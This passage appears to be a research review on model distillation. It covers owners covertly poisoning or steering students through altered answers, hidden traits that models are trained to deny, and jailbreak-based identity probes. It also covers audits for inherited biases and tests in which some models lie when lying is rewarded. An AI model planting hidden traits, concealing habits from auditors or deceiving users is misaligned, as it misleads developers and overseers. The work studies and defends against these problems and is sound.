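The owner doesn't know what the student will be, so it uses a small stand-in, called the proxy, and a set of problems it wants the student to do badly on. The proxy's loss on those problems is higher the worse it does. Training the proxy on a token would move its weights in the direction that makes that token more probable. The token's damage is the dot product of that direction with the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The theorem for a shared base also depends on a dot product between two weight changes, but here the owner decides which way the student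 should go.

Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead move the proxy's weights slightly in the harmful direction and slightly in the opposite one, then compare the two copies:

Δ(t) = [log p(t | θ + εg) − log p(t | θ − εg)] / 2ε

Here ε is a small number. If the damaged copy finds a token more probable than the improved copy does, training on that token should damage a student. The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

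exp( log p_T(t) / τ + λ Δ(t) )

where p_T(t) is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the nudge. When λΔ is 0.2, the token becomes about 22% more likely relative to one with no nudge.

Savani and colleagues used Qwen models as teacher and proxy and a Llama model as the student. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary answers scored 52%. Adding enough randomness to lower the teacher's score by 4 points left the student's score at 52%. Nudges that lowered the teacher's score by the same amount reduced the student's to as little as 40%. In another comparison, the teacher's score fell only from 90% to 89%, while the student's fell from 65% to 56%.

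The method worked even though the proxy and student came from different families, which supports the idea behind the log-linearity account, that different models learn similar things from the same text. The damage would also be hard to spot, because the student's loss on its training text fell as usual while its loss on fresh problems rose. A distiller that tested the student would notice if training had made it worse, but might not notice if it had improved less than it should have.

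### The limits of spoiling

Savani and colleagues judged the teacher by whether its final answers were right and did not assess how readable its output was. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that the method often makes the reasoning ungrammatical. One altered example contained the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". Paying customers would complain about such text, and a distiller could filter it out. The method also roughly doubled the computation needed to generate an answer when the proxy was about half the teacher's size.

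Hartman and colleagues propose making fewer changes. If an owner adds random noise of variance σ² to the scores at k places in a text, the expected divergence from the teacher's normal output is at most kσ²/2. Altering 10 tokens instead of 1,000 cuts this limit a hundredfold. Their method, TraceGuard, targets sentences that set out the next step in the reasoning or revisit the last one, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". It finds them by looking for common words that signal a change of direction, so it doesn't need a proxy. Students trained on the altered reasoning did worse than students trained on the original, and the altered text stayed coherent.

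All this work concerns written-out reasoning. Leading companies already hide most of their models' reasoning, which leaves them less text to alter, so these results may overstate what a commercial owner could do.

Cruder alterations mostly fail as defences. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a Qwen student on 10,000 answers from a larger Qwen model after applying one of nine defences. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of defence.

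| Change to the teacher's answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | about 60% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | about 68% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Removing the working was the only change that seriously harmed the student, but it harmed the teacher's usefulness even more. Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts hardly affected the student's mathematics but lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, so a distiller that tested only technical skills would have missed the effect.

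The comparison favours the distiller because the student was already a capable instruction-following model, so its good results may owe more to its earlier training than to the altered answers. A state starting from a raw base model would have less earlier training to rely on. Jiang also did not test antidistillation sampling, which uses far more carefully chosen changes.

### From spoiling to steering

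The mathematics of antidistillation sampling allows the owner to pursue goals other than making the student perform worse. Savani and colleagues point out that the loss ℓ can measure almost any ability the owner wants to influence, though they tested only damage to reasoning and knowledge. An owner that could express a political preference as a loss might, in principle, use the same method to push a student towards it.

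The closest demonstration uses a harmless habit. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted the method to make a student favour the green tokens of a watermark. An ordinary watermark raises every green token equally, including odd ones. Xu and colleagues instead change the score of token t in proportion to

q_t · (1 − L) if t is green, and −q_t · L if it is not

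where q_t is the proxy's probability for t and L is its total probability for all green tokens. Suppose L is 50%. A green word to which the proxy gives 40% gets a nudge of 0.20, while a green word at 1% gets only 0.005. The nudges thus fall on words that a student is likely to learn and a reader is unlikely to notice.

Xu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, conversation and programming, with students from the Qwen and Llama families. For the same teacher accuracy in mathematics, the false-alarm probability was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary watermark. Either figure would be weak grounds for an accusation, since a probability of 0.01 allows up to one innocent model in a hundred to fail the test. But the owner can get a surer answer by testing more. Xu and colleagues calculate the probability as

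p = exp( −2n (g − γ)² )

where n is the number of contexts, g is the student's average probability of choosing a green token and γ is again the green share of the vocabulary. If γ is 50% and g is 51.5%, then 10,000 contexts give a p of about 0.01, and 100,000 give one below 10⁻¹⁹.

The effect weakened when only some answers were marked, and neither method worked well when the marked share was small. This seriously limits both methods in practice, because an owner would probably alter answers only for accounts it suspected. The stronger settings in this comparison also left the teacher solving only about half of a set of school mathematics problems, which no company would accept for ordinary customers.

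The experiment shows that an owner can choose a small habit in advance and train it into a model from another family using ordinary-looking answers, but it doesn't show that the habit could be loyalty to a country. Phantom Transfer and the triggers designed for distillation come closer to showing this, but their teachers had special instructions or special training. So far, researchers can steer a foreign developer's student on a small scale, but there is no documented case of a company doing it.

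### The advice to American companies

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected malicious distillers to reduce what the distillers gain. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, this applies to requests that a company has identified with high confidence, and the company should not tell the user. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct routes to an answer, and variations in style. Safety researchers and outside evaluators, however, should be told of any changes.

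The agencies propose altering answers to make the student model perform worse, not to steer its behavior. Jiang's evidence suggests that varying the style or reaching the correct answer in different ways would do little, because these changes resemble the paraphrases that did not harm his student. Shallower reasoning is more likely to work, at least in mathematics. The advisory is evidence that the government wants companies to alter answers, but not that they do so.

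The agencies also say that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when blocked. A distiller with thousands of accounts could send the same prompt through several of them and compare the answers. It could also switch quickly to a new model. Anthropic says that when it released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The altered answers might therefore make up only a small part of the final training set, and Xu and colleagues' fingerprints stopped working when their share of the training data was small.

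Companies will also misjudge some customers. SecureWorld notes that a distillation campaign can look much like heavy business use or a large round of testing. A friendly government collecting a few million answers for its national model could be misjudged in the same way, and it would receive no warning. If its inspectors then tested the foreign model through an ordinary account, they would see different answers from the ones in the national model's training set.

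## Tests of cleaning the data and auditing the student

An adopting state can't control what a teacher's owner does to the answers it sells, but the state can filter or reword them, choose which base model to train on them, limit how much training changes that model, and examine the finished student. Researchers have tested all of these measures, mostly one at a time and mostly on planted preferences for animals or public figures.

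### Filtering the answers

Draganov and colleagues tried several filters on their Phantom Transfer data for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. One filter flagged answers with words that were unusually common in the set, and another used an AI judge to look for suspicious themes. They also tested versions with information no real inspector would have. They let the word filter compare the set with clean answers, and told the judge the favoured subject, the method of the attack and the name of the teacher.

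No filter flagged more than 6% of the affected answers. The informed judge did best on the pro-British set, flagging 5.8%, but flagged only 1.4% of the pro-Catholic set. Without the extra information, the word filter and the judge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, respectively, so a flag did not indicate that an answer came from the biased teacher. The same filters removed every example of a cruder attack, which inserted the unusual word "BadMagick" into the training text.

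The 6% figure comes from a test on answers that had already passed a word list and three readings by an AI judge. A state that filters raw answers would probably catch more on its first pass, but the answers left would be much like those tested here.

Deleting the flagged answers had little effect on the students. On average, they named the favoured subject 51% of the time after the informed judge had filtered the data, compared with 58% after the researchers had removed a random tenth of it. These averages are taken over GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the four subjects.

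They also trained a small model on examples from the four affected sets and a clean one. It identified which of the five an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, so a single answer evidently carries very little information about its teacher. Removing every answer that the small model did not classify as clean ended GPT-4.1 mini's preference for Stalin, but GPT-4.1 mini still named Reagan 56% of the time.

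Filtering worked no better in a test where teacher and student shared a base model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from the AuditBench test suite. Each version has a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and has learned to deny it. Prasanna and colleagues trained students, which were copies of the original Llama, on each version's answers to everyday prompts. The share of answers that an AI grader judged to show the habit ranged from about 0.01% to more than 80%, depending on the habit. Removing those answers did not significantly change how often the students later admitted to the habit.

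### Rewriting the answers

Rewriting has a larger effect. When GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer in the Phantom Transfer data, the average across the same students and subjects fell from 58% to 36%. Some of the reductions were large, although Draganov and colleagues call them marginal. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, named Reagan 24% of the time instead of 78%. But the same student named the United Kingdom more often after the rewriting, 52% of the time instead of 36%. That rise may be chance, because each figure is based on only 50 questions. Either way, a state could not count on rewriting to remove a particular preference.

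Prasanna and colleagues measured how rewriting a teacher's answers affects both the hidden trait and the student's mathematical ability. They told a Qwen teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, collected its answers to everyday prompts and hard mathematics problems, and filtered out references to the animal. A Llama student trained on these answers named the animal 34% of the time and solved 77% of the test problems. When Llama reworded each answer in a single pass before training, the preference fell to 5%, but the mathematics score fell to 53%, partly because Llama shortened the long solutions. When it reworded them in chunks of about 1,400 characters, the preference was 11% and the mathematics score 73%. The state wants the student to learn the teacher's way of working through a problem, and rewriting can easily remove that along with the trait.

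A model that paraphrases training data can also add a trait of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. An AI judge discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gap was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically clear for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the gap for dolphins was still 18 points.

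Blank and colleagues obtained a similar result with tigers and Llama 3.1. A state should therefore be careful about which model does the rewriting, especially if that model shares a base with the student.

### Rephrasing the prompts and mixing teachers

The state can also change the prompts while keeping the teacher's answers. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that when teacher and student share a base model, small changes such as rephrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress transfer through lists of numbers. Mixing lists from several teachers usually suppressed it too, even when teachers from different model families had the same preference.

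Later tests of rephrasing are less encouraging. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained students on a biased teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Many students still acquired the teacher's preference after the researchers rephrased the prompts, but they had reworded only the layout instructions, not the problems. Prasanna and colleagues reworded the whole prompt in their experiment with Qwen and Llama, which lowered the preference from 34% to 22% without reducing mathematics performance.

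Mixing teachers is hard because, as Prasanna and colleagues point out, a developer seldom has several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases. The researchers therefore tried replacing 5% to 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own. This weakened the preference, but the student also learned less mathematics, so the state would gain little over distilling less.

### Why both results can hold

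*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that lightly rewording the prompts, while keeping the teacher's numbers, stops transfer. The Phantom Transfer experiments kept the prompts and rewrote every answer, but transfer still occurred. These findings seem to contradict each other, but the fact that the experiments changed different halves of the data partly explains the difference.

The signal also probably takes a different form in each kind of text. In lists of numbers, it lies mainly in divergence tokens, where two numbers were almost equally likely and the teacher's preference decided between them. Where these near ties occur depends on all the preceding text, including the prompt. If the student is trained on the same list after a different prompt, the number at that point may no longer reflect the trait. Teachers from different families also have near ties in different places,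 so their lists don't push the student in a consistent direction.

In everyday prose, some of the signal lies in what the teacher mentions, which a rewriter usually keeps. If this explanation is right, rephrasing prompts should help less with prose than with numbers. The fall from 34% to 22% in Prasanna and colleagues' mixture of prose and mathematics is consistent with that, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of rewording on both kinds of data with the same models. Gisler and colleagues' dolphin experiment complicates this, because the wording of ordinary sentences carried the preference between copies of one model even when the meaning was fixed. A state on the same-family route may therefore have to deal with signals in both content and wording.

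### A different base and fewer distinct answers

Changing the student's base model can block a complicated trait. Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has different weights from the AuditBench teachers, on the same answers as their 70B students. When questioned most directly, the 8B students admitted to the secret habit 18% of the time and the 70B students 65%. The change of base model may not explain the whole gap, because the 8B model is also much smaller and a student can have a habit without being able to describe it.

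Simpler traits cross this barrier more easily, as shown by the preference for animals that passed from Qwen to Llama. A state that can't afford its own pre-training could still separate student from teacher by downloading a base model from an unrelated developer, but it would also get any traits in that model's weights.

The easiest effective measure in these experiments was to use fewer distinct answers. Prasanna and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but replaced one pass through 16,000 answers with sixteen passes through 1,000. The Llama student's preference for the animal fell from 34% to 2%, and its performance in mathematics did not decline. They suggest that a student that sees the same answers many times memorises their wording instead of picking up the faint pattern that runs through all of them. In experiments with lists of numbers, repeating examples also transmitted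 less of the trait than adding new ones.

A set of that size is also small enough for officials to read, but the test covered only preferences for three animals.

### Holding the student back during training

*Liminal Training* (2025) reports that two small Qwen models acquired their teacher's trait in a sudden jump within the first 10 to 20 training steps. If that is typical, a developer might keep the trait out by restraining the student at the start and letting it learn freely later. The method, called liminal training, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

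loss = −log p_student(answer) + λ · KL(base ‖ student)

The second term measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of its own base model. The developer can use this method without knowing what the trait is. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' version, λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

Yanagisawa and colleagues tested liminal training on five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. When the training data were worked mathematics solutions, ordinary training raised the probability of the teacher's animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. The students' mathematics scores improved by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. Some individual results were worse. Liminal training still raised Gemma's probability of naming the wolf by 20 points, compared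 with 54 for ordinary training, and it improved Llama 3's mathematics score by 7 points less than ordinary training did.

They also found that the early jump is not a general rule. In many runs the trait spiked and faded, or became less likely than before training. A student tested only at the end can therefore show less of the trait than it did halfway through. Stopping training early did not prevent transfer. Freezing some of the student's layers reduced it only partly, while increasingly worsening the student's performance in mathematics.

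In one experiment, the teacher and student came from different model families. GPT-4.1 nano wrote mathematics solutions in French, and a small Qwen student trained on them began to answer English questions in French. Over the course of training, an average of 75% of its answers were in French. With liminal training the figure stayed at 5.5%, the same as before training, but the mathematics score reached 52%, compared with 59% without it. Applying the penalty only in the last pass left 39% of answers in French. A penalty that grew throughout training, and so was strongest late, suppressed the French completely but lowered the mathematics score further, to 41%. Because the French was visible in the training data, this experiment is weaker evidence about hidden traits.

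The penalty keeps the student close to its base model. If a state downloaded that base from abroad, liminal training would help to keep out the teacher's traits but would also preserve any already in the base's weights. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to test misalignment, but they could not get it to transfer reliably even without the penalty, so they have no evidence on whether the method blocks more dangerous traits.

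Other methods target a specific trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tests a control that limits how far training can move the student in the trait's direction. The control cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of performance on the main task.

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the student under a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt, so that the student learns to show the trait only on request. Prasanna and colleagues found that this worked better when the prompt named the trait more exactly. Telling the student that it loved owls suppressed a preference for owls far better than telling it that it loved animals. A state that fears a bias towards a foreign company, but does not know which one, would not know what to write in the prompt.

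### Questioning the finished student

Draganov and colleagues audited Gemma-3 students in three ways. They asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. In a prefill audit, they started the student's reply with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it continue. They also used Petri, an automated system in which one AI model questions the student at length and another reads the conversation.

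Direct questioning flagged students trained on the pro-Reagan data in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. At those rates, if one in ten candidate models had an inherited preference, testing 100 models would flag all 10 affected ones and 27 clean ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The questions also suited this trait, which was a favourite the students would state. Prefill audits gave mixed results. Scores from Petri, the most elaborate of the three methods, differed little between affected and clean students.

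Some students favoured Catholicism mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning and prefill audits did much worse on these students, presumably because the auditor had no reason to mention him. Cleaning the data before training had not removed this conditional preference, even when the informed judge filtered the data or another model reworded it.

Questioning works better when the student has inherited a hidden habit without fully learning to deny it. The AuditBench teachers had learned to deny their habits and admitted them in 22% of answers under the most direct questioning. The students that Prasanna and colleagues distilled from them did so in 65%. An AI auditor that did not know the habits could identify the general topic from three of a student's answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the teachers. For 12 of the 14 habits, students of a clean teacher admitted to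 the habit in at most 1.5% of answers, so distillation itself did not produce the admissions. For the other two habits, the rate was 16.5%, mostly because the questions prompted the student to invent a goal.

A state could use this to test a teacher by distilling a suspect open-weight model into the base model it came from and then questioning the student. It should save copies throughout training, because some students' answers disclosed the habit most often partway through, before training also taught them to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues' 65% is an average of the results from each student's best copy.

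However, the method usually failed when teachers had learned concealment through a different kind of training, with students confessing only 7% of the time. Those teachers may have hidden the habit more thoroughly, or may no longer have represented it in a form that a student could learn to describe.

### Reading the trait from the data

Hu and colleagues look for the trait before any student exists. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best fits the data. It puts 128 adjustable vectors in place of a model's system prompt and tunes them until the otherwise unchanged model predicts the training answers as well as possible. SALVE then prompts the model to write out its system prompt in words. It builds this text sentence by sentence, each time keeping the four versions that best predict the data.

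Given lists of numbers from Qwen teachers instructed to favor cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method did so in 7 runs, and seven other earlier methods never did. When Hu and colleagues mixed in unbiased lists, SALVE still named the animal whenever the mixture contained enough biased data to change a student. SALVE was much less reliable when a steering vector, rather than an instruction, had biased the teacher. Steering may be closer to the case of a commercial model whose traits come from training.

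In most of these tests, the same model wrote and read the data, which isn't possible for a state that distils a closed model such as Claude. The test closest to that situation used preference data that a small OLMo model had selected for sycophancy or misalignment, and models from other families read it. For almost every reader, at least one of three runs described the trait well, but individual runs could miss it. One prompt recovered with Qwen described an entity that spreads misery, while another, from the sycophancy data, only recommended a playful tone.

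### Reading the trait from the weights

Once the student exists, the state can compare its weights with those of its base. Amjith and colleagues do this with what they call a weight lens. For each word w in a list, they find the direction τ_w that represents the word in the base model's activations. They then measure how strongly the weight changes ΔW write in that direction, adding up the results over the matrices m that feed into the activations:

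score(w) = Σ_m ‖ τ_wᵀ ΔW_m ‖²

The lens was tested on 30 students that had learned a favourite animal or colour from lists of numbers. It ranked the correct word first out of 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the wrong first choices were closely related words, such as "kitten" for "cat". When the choice was limited to 30 animals or colours, the lens ranked the correct one first for 25 students. Ranking the same options by the probabilities in the student's answers put the correct one first for at most 17.

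The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no planted trait. Amjith and colleagues could distinguish students with a planted trait from those without one almost perfectly, but only by comparing each student with ten others trained on a neutral teacher's lists. A state distilling a closed foreign model has no version of the teacher that it knows to be neutral. A disposition such as denying certain historical facts may also not correspond to any single word that the lens could find.

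Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, use several students instead of a list of words. They have one teacher write answers for ten kinds of task, including code, news summaries and sequences of names, and train a separate student, a copy of the base model, on each set. The teacher's trait should change all the students in much the same way, while what they learn about the tasks should vary from set to set. Their method, STIFLE, therefore favours directions in which the average weight change is large compared with its variance across students.

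Suppose the trait moves every copy by about 1 unit, with a variance of 0.01, while a skill moves them by 5 units on average, with a variance of 4. The ratio of mean to variance is 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, even though the skill accounts for more of the change.

In Qwen students that had learned a preference for an animal, removing this direction suppressed the preference and left task performance almost unchanged. Egan and colleagues could also identify the trait from the direction. When they moved the weights along it by several times the normal amount, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

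The method requires a shared base model and has been tested on only one model, trained with low-rank LoRA. It also returns the most consistent direction whether or not that direction is a trait, so it might return a teacher's habitual politeness first. Egan and colleagues leave traits that depend on a trigger to later work, and these traits may not appear equally in every set, as the method requires.

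### What the auditor must know in advance

Inoculation prompting and masking divergence tokens require knowing the trait. Rephrasing prompts, repeating fewer answers and liminal training do not, although Egan and colleagues write that all existing defences do. The methods that work without this knowledge need other things, such as the student's base weights, a rewriter that the state trusts, or a model close enough to the teacher to read its data. In the table, "X% to Y%" gives the rates at which students named the favoured subject or animal before and after the measure.

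| Method | Condition tested | Effect | Cost | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by informed AI judge | Phantom Transfer prose, two GPT students | 58% to 51% | 1% to 6% of the affected answers | The trait and how it entered the data |
| Rewriting whole answers | Phantom Transfer prose, two GPT students | 58% to 36% | Not measured | A trusted rewriter |
| Rewriting answers in chunks | Qwen teacher, Llama student | 34% to 11% | Mathematics from 77% to 73% | A trusted rewriter |
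| Rephrasing prompts | Qwen teacher, Llama student | 34% to 22% | None found | Nothing about the trait |
| 1,000 answers, repeated | Qwen teacher, Llama student | 34% to 2% | None found | Nothing about the trait |
| Inoculation prompting | Qwen teacher, Llama student | Strong only if the prompt names the trait | Little | The exact trait |
| Liminal training | Five models, shared base, mathematics | Average rise of 0.9 points instead of 3.3 | 0.8 points of mathematics; extra computation | The student's base model |
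| Direct questioning | Pro-Reagan Gemma students | Alarm in 100% of evaluations | Alarm in 30% for a clean model | Questions that touch on the trait, and any trigger |
| SALVE | Lists of numbers, Qwen | Right animal in 18 of 20 runs | Computation | A model close to the teacher |
| Weight lens | Lists of numbers, Qwen | Right word first for 24 of 30 students | Very little | Base weights; neutral students for comparison |
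| STIFLE | Ten tasks, Qwen, shared base | Preference suppressed | Little loss on the tasks | Several data sets from one teacher; base weights |

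## What released models show

Outsiders cannot compare a commercial model with a version trained without the foreign teacher's answers, so they must infer inheritance from how the released model behaves. If it resembles a foreign model, the resemblance may come from that model's answers, from similar text on the open web, or from training that its own developer designed.

### Models that name the wrong maker

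The best-known sign of distillation is a model that names another company as its maker. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for this. The test started with 50 questions about the model's origins, such as which company had developed it. A program inserted these into jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, and kept reworking the ones that succeeded. GPT-4o mini then compared each answer with a short statement of the model's true origin.

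Each of the three scores is the share of attempts that produced a wrong answer, but they define "wrong" differently. The loose score counts any contradiction about the model's identity. The strict score counts only answers in which the model takes on another known identity, such as Claude or GPT. For the hard score, the prompt must also contain no identity-related keywords, so that the prompt cannot have suggested the answer. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 78% to 90% of the answers counted under the loose score were actually wrong, compared with 96% or more under the strict score.

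DeepSeek-V3 scored 34%, 25% and 7%, so most of its false identities probably came in reply to prompts that already contained a relevant keyword. Even 7% is higher than the rate an ordinary user would see, because the program reuses the jailbreaks that work.

The three most suspicious models were GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which said that OpenAI had created it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers. Qwen-Max's false identities involved Claude 32% of the time. It typically declined to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own. Lee and colleagues infer that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. Using Claude's characteristic way of refusing along with its name is better evidence of distillation than using the name alone, though a model could also have learned such refusals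 from transcripts online.

Web text could produce many of these answers without deliberate distillation. People post chatbot conversations online, so a model pre-trained on the web learns that an assistant asked about its maker often answers "OpenAI". Lee and colleagues' figures support this explanation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a strict score of 28.8%, higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Lee and colleagues interpret high scores in base models as a sign of heavier distillation, but developers usually train on a teacher's answers during fine-tuning, which base models have not yet been through.

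The test can also miss a distilled model. Microsoft trained Phi-4 heavily on GPT's outputs, yet Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft as its maker, or Microsoft and OpenAI together. Lee and colleagues think Phi-4's developers deliberately curated the training data about the model's identity.

Their other measure uses an AI judge to rate how similar two models' answers are, on a scale from 1 to 5. They applied it to six Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so the teacher was known. On mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 itself scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview. The student's scores for its teacher and for another company's model differed by only 0.02, so the measure is poor evidence of which model taught which.

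### Kimi and Claude

Users noticed in January 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once in 320 answers, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

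How consistently a model gives the same wrong name is more informative than how often it gives a wrong one. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but the names were scattered over more than a dozen identities. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in 95% to 100% of cases. Ordinary web text does not easily explain this, since ChatGPT is much more famous than Claude. Training on Claude's answers would explain it, and so would pre-training data that happened to include many public transcripts of Claude.

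Anthropic's models have also introduced themselves as Qwen in Chinese and as DeepSeek-V3 in Russian, though Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Claude probably makes this mistake in Chinese because Chinese text written by AI comes largely from Chinese models and Anthropic trained Claude's identity less thoroughly in that language, not because Anthropic distilled Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, gave many wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but none in Chinese.

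The evidence for Kimi K3 is less stable. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that the model called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers through Moonshot's interface on 17 July 2026. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Three days later, the researchers found no such claims in 40 more answers, and they suspect that Moonshot had changed the hosted service.

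Some answers users saw may have come from Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and displayed the replies as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some users of coding tools. An investigator can rule out forwarding by running downloaded weights on a separate machine.

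In experiments by Ryan Greenblatt, summarised in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, K3 completed sentences about itself with dated product identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Forwarding does not explain this, because the real Claude models never gave these identifiers for themselves. Programmers type them into software that calls Claude, so K3 may have learned them from code or usage logs instead of from Claude's answers.

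### The watermark claim

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business Network that "we are finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, as The Standard reported. He named no models and gave no technical evidence. That week OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

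Cheung argues that Lee and colleagues' results corroborate Bessent, but they do so only if "watermark" means any trace of a foreign model. Output that names OpenAI as a model's maker does not show the keyed pattern of a true watermark. Bessent may have been using the word loosely. In an October interview, he said that Kimi believes it is Claude, as 張 (2026) reports in *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫*.

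To show that a model carries a real watermark, a tester would need to count how often it chooses tokens on the watermark's green list and compare that with chance. Suppose the owner's key puts 25% of the vocabulary on the green list at each token, and a Chinese model chooses green tokens 25.5% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, the z-score is about 1.2, which chance could easily explain. Over a million tokens, it is about 11.5, far beyond what chance would produce, provided the tester has left out repeated phrases. A published result would therefore need to give the number of tokens, the z-score and the exact version of the model.

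The tester should also repeat the count with many random keys, which ought to find nothing, and on models released before the owner began marking its text. Otherwise a search across many models will turn up false matches. Trying ten companies' keys on 20 models with a threshold of 1 in 100 produces two false matches on average, even if no model has learned a mark. The owner could deposit its key with an independent laboratory beforehand to show that nobody picked the key to fit the result.

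The test should use downloaded weights where they exist, because a Chinese company could be passing off an American model's answers as its own. Those answers could contain the American company's watermark even if the Chinese model had learned nothing from them.

### Refusals and honesty

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they copied. By September it said flatly that Claude's safeguards do not transfer, though it published no measurements of a distilled model's refusals.

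Government tests of models suspected of being distilled from others are consistent with this. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

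These tests compare Chinese models with American ones, not with the same Chinese models before distillation, so they can't show whether a student lost its teacher's refusals or came from a developer that put little work into safety. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the developer matters. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, is also among the developers Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, but CAISI found the model potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated (NIST, 2026).

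A student model trained on Claude's answers cannot inherit all of Claude's safeguards. Anthropic blocks certain requests with separate programs, called classifiers, whose workings are not in the training data. The student could learn Claude's own refusals, but only if the training set includes them, and a developer who asks Claude about programming will collect few. Skills are less confined to the subject of the questions. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a student move towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

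Kimi K3 rarely gave deceptive answers, however, when *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* put models in five situations that rewarded a lie. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document it never received, and promises to hire only candidates who say yes. K3 gave a deceptive answer in 1% of 120 trials, compared with 74% for Llama-3.3-70B and 87% for Gemma-3-27B.

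The researchers also counted some of Claude's verbal habits in the answers, including prefaces such as "I want to be direct with you". The first three rows of the table give the share of answers with each habit. Unless the column is labeled otherwise, the model had no identity prompt.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2, told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
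| Honesty preface | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% | 69% |
| Long dashes | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% | 93% |
| Deceptive answers | near 0% | near 0% | 1% | 63–69% | 22% |

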